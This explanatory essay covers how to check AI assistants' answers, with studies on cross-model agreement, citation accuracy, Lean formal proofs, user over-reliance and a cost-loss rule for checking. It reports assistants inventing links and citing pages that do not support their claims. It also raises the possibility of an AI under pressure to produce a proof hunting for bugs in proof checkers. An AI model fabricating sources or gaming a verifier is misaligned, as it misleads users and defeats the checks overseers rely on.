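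Mixing models works better when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 ways Chen divided the data.

Someone with access to a leading model should therefore usually ask it first, then ask a comparably good model from another developer. A different developer alone is not a good reason to use a weaker model. If the answer involves a series of steps, she can paste them in and ask the second model to find a mistake. If it is a bare fact, she should ask the original question again in neutral words. For the Minnesota voter, the second model is most useful if it mentions the 2024 change. If both models repeat the old rule, a third model's agreement would add little, because it probably learned from many of the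 same pages.

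## What do sources, tests and formal proofs buy?

To check who may witness her ballot, the Minnesota voter can read the current statute instead of asking another model. She can also paste the statute into a chat and ask whether the earlier answer agrees with it, which is less work but requires trusting the model to read the statute correctly.

### Judging with the evidence in view

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small open models judge the same claims twice, once closed-book and once with a passage of evidence. They took true claims from FEVER, a public collection of claims with evidence attached, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. The group accepted a claim if at least two of the three models did.

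| Detail changed in the false claims | True claims accepted, closed-book | False claims accepted, closed-book | True claims accepted, with evidence | False claims accepted, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 58% | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| Name | 64% | 12% | 100% | 0% |

For the number claims, closed-book approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Unanimous approval was no better, since all three models accepted 27% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Closed-book judging worked better on names, with a ratio of about 5 for a majority vote and 11 for a unanimous one.

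The models also tended to miss the same errors. All three accepted 15.9% of the false number claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could recognise, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When given the evidence, they never all accepted the same false claim.

This is close to a best case, because each false claim was one edit away from a true one and the passage contradicted it directly. With about 300 false claims of each kind, a result of zero is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. Zhou and Lin therefore ran a harder test with 190 false scientific claims and the abstracts of published papers. The three small models unanimously accepted 10 of the false claims without the abstracts and none with them. Three much larger models did worse without the abstracts, unanimously accepting 21. A majority of the larger models accepted 44 false claims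 without the abstracts and 2 after a check against them.

In practice, somebody has to find the right document. Zhou and Lin replaced the chosen evidence with the results of a crude keyword search, which found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. The models then used the top three search results to recheck the claims they had accepted closed-book. The share of false claims they accepted fell from 21% to 2%, but the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 60% to 33%. Approval after a weak search is therefore good evidence that a claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 15. Rejection is much weaker evidence that a claim is false, because the models also rejected two-thirds of the true claims. When an assistant reports that it "found no support" for a claim, the search may simply have been poor.

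Evidence can also distract from a flaw in the claim itself. When models voted without a reference, the majority accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims. The same models accepted 14% when they had a reference to compare the claims against.

### When the evidence includes the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found a very large gain from supplying documents. They asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. A model scores higher if it finds more of the claims with a given rating, and lower if it gives that rating to other claims.

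Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. DeVerna and colleagues then gave them summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup, which used GPT-4o, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Across models, scores improved by an average of 233%.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. Because the models never had to reach a verdict from the evidence alone, the study can't support DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited by access to information rather than by reasoning. It does show that models can make good use of a fact-check that a person has already written.

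Letting the models search the web themselves gave mixed results. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article for 46% of claims. Two Gemini models scored lower with search and almost never gave a link. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap between developers may have closed.

*From Articles to Premises* (2026) reports that scores on true-or-false verdicts rose by 4 to 7 points when each piece of evidence made sense by itself. A rule pasted into a chat should therefore include its date and any definitions it depends on.

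### Does the page exist, and does it support the claim?

An assistant that searches usually gives links, and clicking one is the easiest grounded check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten systems released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% didn't open. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy, so those pages had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, though, so some of them may have been real pages that were later removed.

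"Deep research" systems, which run many searches and write longer reports with more links, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary assistants with search. Most of that difference came from Google's system, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. Results also differed by subject. In a second test, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links failed to open, compared with only 4% of its mathematics links.

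Developers can largely prevent dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a link works, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model had the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged as dead.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. If four of an answer's seven citations meet that test, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. In the same project, statements that none of the listed sources supported made up roughly a quarter to nearly a half of the statements from AI search tools across 303 questions, according to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. For one deep research system, the figure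 was 97.5%. An AI model checked whether the sources supported the statements, though the researchers had compared its judgements with those of human raters.

Two other measurements from that period fall in the same range. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that a Stanford-led study, published in Nature Communications in April 2025, found that the linked pages did not support about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o3 Deep Research got nearly 66% of its citations right on 100 complex research tasks.

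These figures come from older systems, and several of the tests asked for long answers or opinions on debated topics. In the Stanford news test from February 2026, where each question had a single short answer, assistants that found the right page nearly always read it correctly. So a link cited for one date or figure is probably more reliable than one of forty links in a long report. A statement that its linked page doesn't support may still be true, because the assistant could have learned it in training and attached a page that doesn't mention it. The claim is then no better supported than a closed-book answer.

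Readers can learn little about any of this from the number of links. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions. Of the summaries, 327 cited nothing, and the rest cited an average of 8.5 sources, more than most readers will open. To save time, a reader can ask the assistant for the exact sentence that supports a claim, then search the cited page for it. If the sentence isn't there, the reader has found a problem without reading the whole page.

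### Is the page right?

Even when the page exists and supports the answer, both can be wrong. For example, an assistant might accurately quote an old leaflet from a county election office that clearly states Minnesota's former witness rule.

Full Fact published an analysis in August 2026 that shows how much AI assistants' answers depend on the sources available to them. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false or doubtful claim they were checking. They asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT the question just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

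Many of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model identified a fake photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as footage of a different march in May 2026. A user who compared those four answers would have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

Publishing the article often helped. Every model that had been fooled by the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was genuine. Grok withdrew a false claim about a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

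OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a connection meant for software developers, not the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website gave correct answers when Google retried the same questions. These objections are fair reasons not to treat the 39 errors as representative of everyday use, but they don't explain why the same models often did better once a fact-check was online.

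After Full Fact publishes an article about a fake picture, several assistants may reject the picture because they all rely on that article. The user then has one source for that conclusion, however many assistants she asks. It is a good source, but she could have read it directly.

### When several sources are really one

Ten web pages that copied the same press release have an error correlation of 1 and count as a single source. They may look unrelated because they have different owners and designs. Shared wording suggests copying, as does a shared oddity such as the same misspelt name or out-of-date figure. The best remedy is to trace the claim to whoever first had a way of knowing it, such as the court, the laboratory or the election office.

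Copying can also undo a correction. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, analyses a simple model with 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. Normally, copies are replaced one at a time with the version found in most of three randomly chosen copies. If someone pauses this process and corrects copies at random, nine corrections bring the expected number of wrong copies just below half. But it takes 23 to be 95% sure that the right version will eventually take over, partly because random corrections often land on a copy that was already right. Correcting each of the 16 copies once would fix the record for good. Web pages don't follow such a simple rule, but correcting a few pages among many old ones runs into the same problem.

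AI-written pages cause a less visible kind of dependence. Suppose a language model has learned the old rule about ballot witnesses, and a website publishes pages written by that model. An assistant that searches the web may find such a page and cite it. The user thinks she has a grounded check, but the page contains only what another model learned in training, so she is still comparing two closed-book answers.

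Businesses now design web pages to attract AI citations, and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) lists the features most often recommended for this, including summary boxes and lists of frequently asked questions. It recorded answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to the providers' own websites. In Gemini's answers, 83% of citations went to third parties, including 13% to the discussion site Reddit. A provider's website is a good source for its opening hours but a poor one for the quality of its service. An unsigned Reddit post may be more independent, but the reader knows less about who wrote it.

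In one case from Full Fact's analysis, an AI model cited fabricated pages as evidence. Full Fact's reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about the mayor's policies. It linked to fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks. It is unknown whether anyone wrote them with AI systems in mind. A reader who clicked on the links would have found that the pages existed and supported the claim, and would have had to judge whether the publisher was reliable to see the problem.

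### Looking for evidence against the answer

Most people who check an answer look for pages that agree with it, and they will usually find some when many pages on the subject are outdated. Searching for evidence against the answer is more likely to reveal a mistake.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried this on medical exam questions. Their main system asked one small model, Qwen3-8B, each question eight times. In one set, the first eight answers all matched on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The model then wrote search queries to find support for other answers, a search engine fetched medical documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents provided.

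Across three sets of questions, the new evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Relevant documents caused these reversals. An instruction to argue against the answer, without documents, overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers in the first set. Irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong ones.

The evidence overturned wrong answers several times as often as right ones, but it left most wrong answers in place. With a neutral instruction, it overturned 12.0% of the 100 wrong answers in the first set and 3.6% of the 646 right ones, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. About two-thirds of the overturned answers had therefore been right, because right answers were far more common to begin with. Of the answers that were not overturned, 88% were right, compared with 87% of all answers before the check. A reversal therefore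 gives users a reason to read the documents, but not to switch answers.

Wang and colleagues improved the procedure's results by also checking whether the eight explanations supported one another. When the system answered only the 55% of unanimous questions that scored best on both measures, its error rate on unanimous questions fell from 13.4% to 9.0%. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions. Another model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers much more readily, abandoning as many as 28% of its correct ones.

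The voter can apply the same idea without any special system by searching for "Minnesota absentee ballot witness law change" instead of looking for pages that repeat the rule she already has. If the rule has changed, that search has a good chance of finding a page that describes the change.

### Recomputing an answer and running code

Users can check some answers themselves. If an assistant says that a floor measuring 4.2 by 3.6 metres has an area of 15.12 square metres, a calculator will confirm it. The calculator's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, but the calculation confirms only the multiplication. It won't show that the user misread the tape measure or needed to allow for tiles broken in cutting. Similarly, redoing the arithmetic in a tax answer finds a mistake in the addition but not an out-of-date tax rate.

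Running a program tests more, but only on the inputs someone tries. Suppose an assistant writes code that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The code will pass tests for every year from 1901 to 2099 and fail on 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the assistant also wrote the tests, it may have left out 2100 for the same reason it got the rule wrong. Tests are more informative when they come from someone else or from known results.

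A proof can cover every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, and the new code passed zlib's existing tests. The AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input, using Lean, the system whose development de Moura leads.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do the checking by hand,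 but the number of steps makes a computer necessary.

A small example shows the procedure. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, call the numbers a and b.

1. Since a is even, a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. Since b is even, b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. Substituting, a + b = 2m + 2n.
4. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is the definition of even.

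In Lean, each of these steps must follow from a stated or implied rule, and a small core program called the kernel checks that it does. If the fourth line were 2m + 2n = 2mn, the kernel would reject the proof, even if every other line were correct and a famous mathematician had written it. A research proof may expand into millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, how it was found, or how well the code is written. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in a post quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, called some of the code "horrible" but soon satisfied himself that it contained a proof.

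Even the people who prepare a proof for the checker don't need to understand all of it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own results, and a team led by Johan Commelin turned its proof into Lean code. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Formal checking of this kind addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result their work relies on.

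### Does the theorem say what the reader thinks?

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. A person still has to decide whether that statement matches the headline, and small conventions can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about differences that isn't the one they intended. A statement is also provable if nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, "Every odd number divisible by four is prime" is provable because no odd number is divisible by four.

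OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why a reader has to look at exactly what a theorem states. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that OpenAI published the result in September 2026 together with a proof in Lean. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite. Hales includes it in a list of formalised theorems under the name "forced blowup", where "forced" means that an outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who saw only a headline about fluids blowing up might suppose that Lean had checked the same result for a fluid with no outside force, and could not learn otherwise from the kernel's verdict.

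OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two don't match. AI systems often translate written mathematics into Lean, and a mistranslated step can produce a valid formal proof of something slightly different from the original. He concludes that the formal check may offer no confidence in the written argument. He is right about that, and it matters to anyone who reads the paper to learn why the fluid blows up. But the theorem in the Lean file has its own proof, so the mismatch doesn't weaken it. Someone who only wants to know whether blowup can happen needs to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, not either proof.

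Hansen also proves that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. He shows that this is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one statement carefully and deciding that it is correct.

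The Lean code supplied with a paper may leave out its main result entirely. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had supplied only "some Lean code" and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, so readers who assumed the code verified a whole paper were drawing their own conclusion.

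The same care applies to OpenAI's papers of December 4 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces shaped like a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many, and anyone who uses that claim is relying on the papers.

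### What else is in the trusted base?

The kernel itself can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

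A second checker helps here for the same reason that a second source does. The Lean (2026) release notes explain that nanoda, a checker written separately, didn't have the same bug. But Kumar had found a different bug in nanoda, and a single malicious proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger both, but they protect less well against a person, or an AI under pressure to produce a proof, that looks for a bug in each.

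Software can also fail in places its proofs don't cover. In April 2026 someone used Claude to attack lean-zip, the formally verified version of zlib, and ran the program 105 million times. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the finding that the program's own code produced no memory errors. The attack did find two bugs outside the proofs. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* explains that one was in the part that opens archive files, which had no theorems about it. The other was in the underlying software that runs every Lean program, and every proof about such a program assumes that this software works correctly.

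A reader who has never run Lean also has to trust the report that a proof passed. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he hasn't studied the proofs himself. He has a point, because every check relies on something else that could itself be checked. Still, this authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a computer can download the file, run a checker on it, and compare the result with what OpenAI or anyone else reported.

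### Why most questions have no such check

A proof checker works on statements that follow from definitions and axioms. The rule about ballot witnesses holds instead because Minnesota's legislature passed it and hasn't repealed it, and finding that out means consulting a record. A programmer could write the statute as formal rules and prove that an unregistered adult citizen qualifies as a witness. But someone would first have to copy the right version of the law into the program, and an error there would make the conclusion unreliable.

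The same is true of most things people ask about. Whether a mushroom is edible depends on its species, and whether a drug is safe depends on what happened to the people who took it. Questions about history depend on surviving documents. Many other questions are too vague to formalise. "Is this a good area to live in?" would need a definition of "good", and most of the disagreement would be about that definition.

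A user can still check parts of some everyday answers mechanically, by recomputing the total in a budget, counting the days to a deadline, or running the formula an assistant wrote for a spreadsheet. Checking the rest requires a source. For the voter, that is the current text of the statute or the county election office, whose staff have to apply the rule when her ballot arrives.

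## How do people actually rely on AI answers?

Many people in the Minnesota voter's position would neither read the statute nor call the election office. People say they check more than their browsing records show. In experiments, the correctness of an AI answer only weakly affects whether people accept it.

### What people say and what the logs show

In a survey across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). That share is of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. Among chatbot users, 42% said they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news. In a British survey by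 Ipsos, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, as Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*.

Browsing records suggest that people rarely click on the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 US adults who let an app track their browsing during March 2025. Their Google searches produced 12,593 pages with an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary. Some of the gap between 8% and 15% may come from the searches themselves, since longer queries and questions were more likely to produce a summary.

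The gap between 42% and 1% doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of visits, and Google shows its summaries to people who never asked for one, often when little depends on the answer. But being watched does seem to change behaviour. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded source clicking at a rate of 64% when 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, and 26% in a larger online experiment. (This is a different Kim from the one who compared models' wrong answers.)

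People seldom open an AI answer's sources, even when told to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine AI systems and told them to judge the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems with one another.

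### Questions put back to the assistant

Users also check answers by questioning the assistant itself, which chat logs record. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 extended conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts that mattered in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. They checked facts in 5.5% of the conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of the others. They may have assumed a polished product was correct, or they may have tested it outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see.

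*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports a higher figure from a larger collection of logs. Biswas and Lin used an AI model to sort 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Their definition is broader than Anthropic's because it includes any user who proposes a correction or an alternative. The conversations also came from people who had chosen to share them, who may not be typical users.

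Most requests for confirmation in these logs go back to the model that wrote the answer, which makes them the weakest kind of second query. Users often had little else to check the answer against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address in the saved record. The 32% figure is probably too high, because the program that detected such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit.

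Checking AI answers looks like a personal habit. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted sources other than the AI on every question and 63 on none, the two most common patterns. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 people never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. An average rate of checking therefore describes few users. People with either habit don't adjust their checking to the question, so they waste effort verifying the boiling point of water or accept an outdated voting rule.

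### Does reliance follow accuracy?

People could manage without opening sources if they could spot wrong answers just by reading the answers. Iizuka's formula for sifting can be used to calculate how much that would help, given how often readers judge an answer correctly. Some experiments have now measured this rate.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three models that are now old and asked how likely each answer was to be right. A first group of 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained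 information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

A second group of 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

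In their online experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each participant eight yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional assistant, Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Added to Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
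|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But even with both, only 51% of the answers people accepted were right, barely more than the 50% of all Theta's answers that were right. Right and wrong answers were unusually hard to tell apart because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. That is also why people who saw only Theta's answers preferred the wrong ones.

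Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is half. People accepted these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. With only three such explanations, the questions may account for some of the difference.

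In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short rationale.

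In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on about half the puzzles, and when the assistant gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender", and they found the same pattern in two more experiments.

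The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, and those people may have been about to fall for the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because access was assigned at random. Access to an assistant that was wrong half the time still raised accuracy slightly overall, from 45.8% to 51% (the average of 71.0% and 31.5%). But it raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, far more than the gain in accuracy justified.

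### Why wrong answers get through

Readers tend to take fluent detail as a sign of knowledge, but a language model also produces it when its answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues got Theta's wrong explanations just by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only how well the explanation is written.

Checking also takes time. When participants in that experiment opened a source, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they had links but ignored them. People often use an assistant to save time, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that double-checking can use up the hours saved.

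A third explanation is that people become less watchful as errors become rarer. If an assistant makes a serious error in three of every hundred answers, someone who checks them all will read about 33 answers for each error, so nearly every check will seem like a waste of time. Axios suggests that people might stop checking once AI is accurate enough. This is plausible, and psychologists have seen something similar in people who search X-ray images for objects that rarely appear. But the experiments described here can't confirm it for AI answers, because their assistants were wrong between about a third and a half of the time. Checking less as errors become rarer is partly sensible, but it becomes a problem when someone who has become less careful with easy questions is just as careless with a question about a tax deadline.

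### Rejecting right answers

People also make mistakes by trusting an assistant too little. When Steyvers and colleagues let participants answer multiple-choice questions with a model's help, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Overall, they did slightly worse than they would have by always keeping the model's answer.

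Some people lose out by not asking the AI. In the first puzzle experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a correct answer followed it 93% of the time. But participants with a correct assistant scored only 71% overall, mainly because they didn't open the chat on nearly half the puzzles.

Whether people lose more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones depends on how often the assistant is right. With an explanation and sources, the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected 20% of Theta's right answers and 23% of its wrong ones. Suppose they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right on 95 of 100 questions. They would reject 19 right answers to catch one wrong one, and finish with 77 correct. This overstates the harm, because people who learned that the assistant was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, and a doubtful user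 can normally look something up instead of guessing. Still, with a good assistant and ordinary questions, unfounded doubt could do more damage than over-reliance, which looks like the main danger in experiments where the assistant is wrong half the time.

### What helps, and what it costs

Making sources quicker to read is the most promising remedy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. They had either the full reference document, relevant passages picked out by a tool, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people judged about as well as with the full document and worked faster. The AI explanations, which amount to a second query, also saved time, but people relied on them too much and judged less accurately. Long answers seemed to make this problem worse.

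When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because more careful people opened sources. Nearly two-thirds of answers were still wrong after a click, even though the pages were real and mostly accurate. Some people may have opened a page without finding the relevant sentence.

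Stated uncertainty helps people judge an AI's answer more than it helps them make better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Readers who know an answer is doubtful still don't know the right one, so a warning is useful mainly to people who can look it up.

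Such warnings may not prompt much checking in everyday use. Biswas and Lin found that the odds of a user asking for support instead of carrying on were only 10% higher after an answer with uncertain wording. Users who saw the model's written-out reasoning leaned towards disputing the answer in one set of logs and towards asking for support in the other. The two sets cover different users and models, so a design that works in one product may not work in another.

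Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, though they still accepted most of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and immediate feedback requires somebody who already knows the answer.

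Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, the psychologists' term for making people think before they can accept advice. According to Biswas and Lin's summary of earlier research, cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. None of the experiments described above tested it. It probably suits puzzles better than facts, because someone who works through the bat-and-ball problem first has something to compare with the assistant's answer. The Minnesota voter could write down who she thinks may witness her ballot before she asks, but if she remembers the old rule, her guess will match the assistant's mistake.

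## When is an unchecked answer good enough?

Whether a phone call to the county election office is worth the Minnesota voter's time depends on how likely the assistant's answer is to be wrong, how likely the call is to reveal the mistake, and how much the mistake would harm her.

### A rule for deciding

Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the time or money a check takes. The check catches an error with probability d and raises a false alarm about a right answer with probability f. Each false alarm wastes r, usually the time it takes to find out that the answer was right. L, c and r must all be in the same unit, whether minutes or money.

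Someone who acts without checking expects to lose qL. If she checks, she pays c, still loses L whenever the check misses an error, and sometimes pays for a false alarm:

expected cost with the check = c + q(1 − d)L + (1 − q)·f·r

The check is worth making if this comes to less than qL, which simplifies to

**q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·r**

A true alarm takes time to sort out as well, and she can subtract that from L.

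The last term keeps the rule from favouring rejecting every answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that doing so would detect every error if false alarms were neither penalised nor limited.

With a perfect check, the rule reduces to q > c ÷ L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies this version, the standard cost-loss model, to deciding when to send AI answers for human review. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

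A check is useful only if its result could change what the user does next. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven AI models simulated decisions about when to test a partner's work. In one, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. Across one group of scenarios, the models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision. People do the same when they ask a fourth assistant about something they have already decided to look up.

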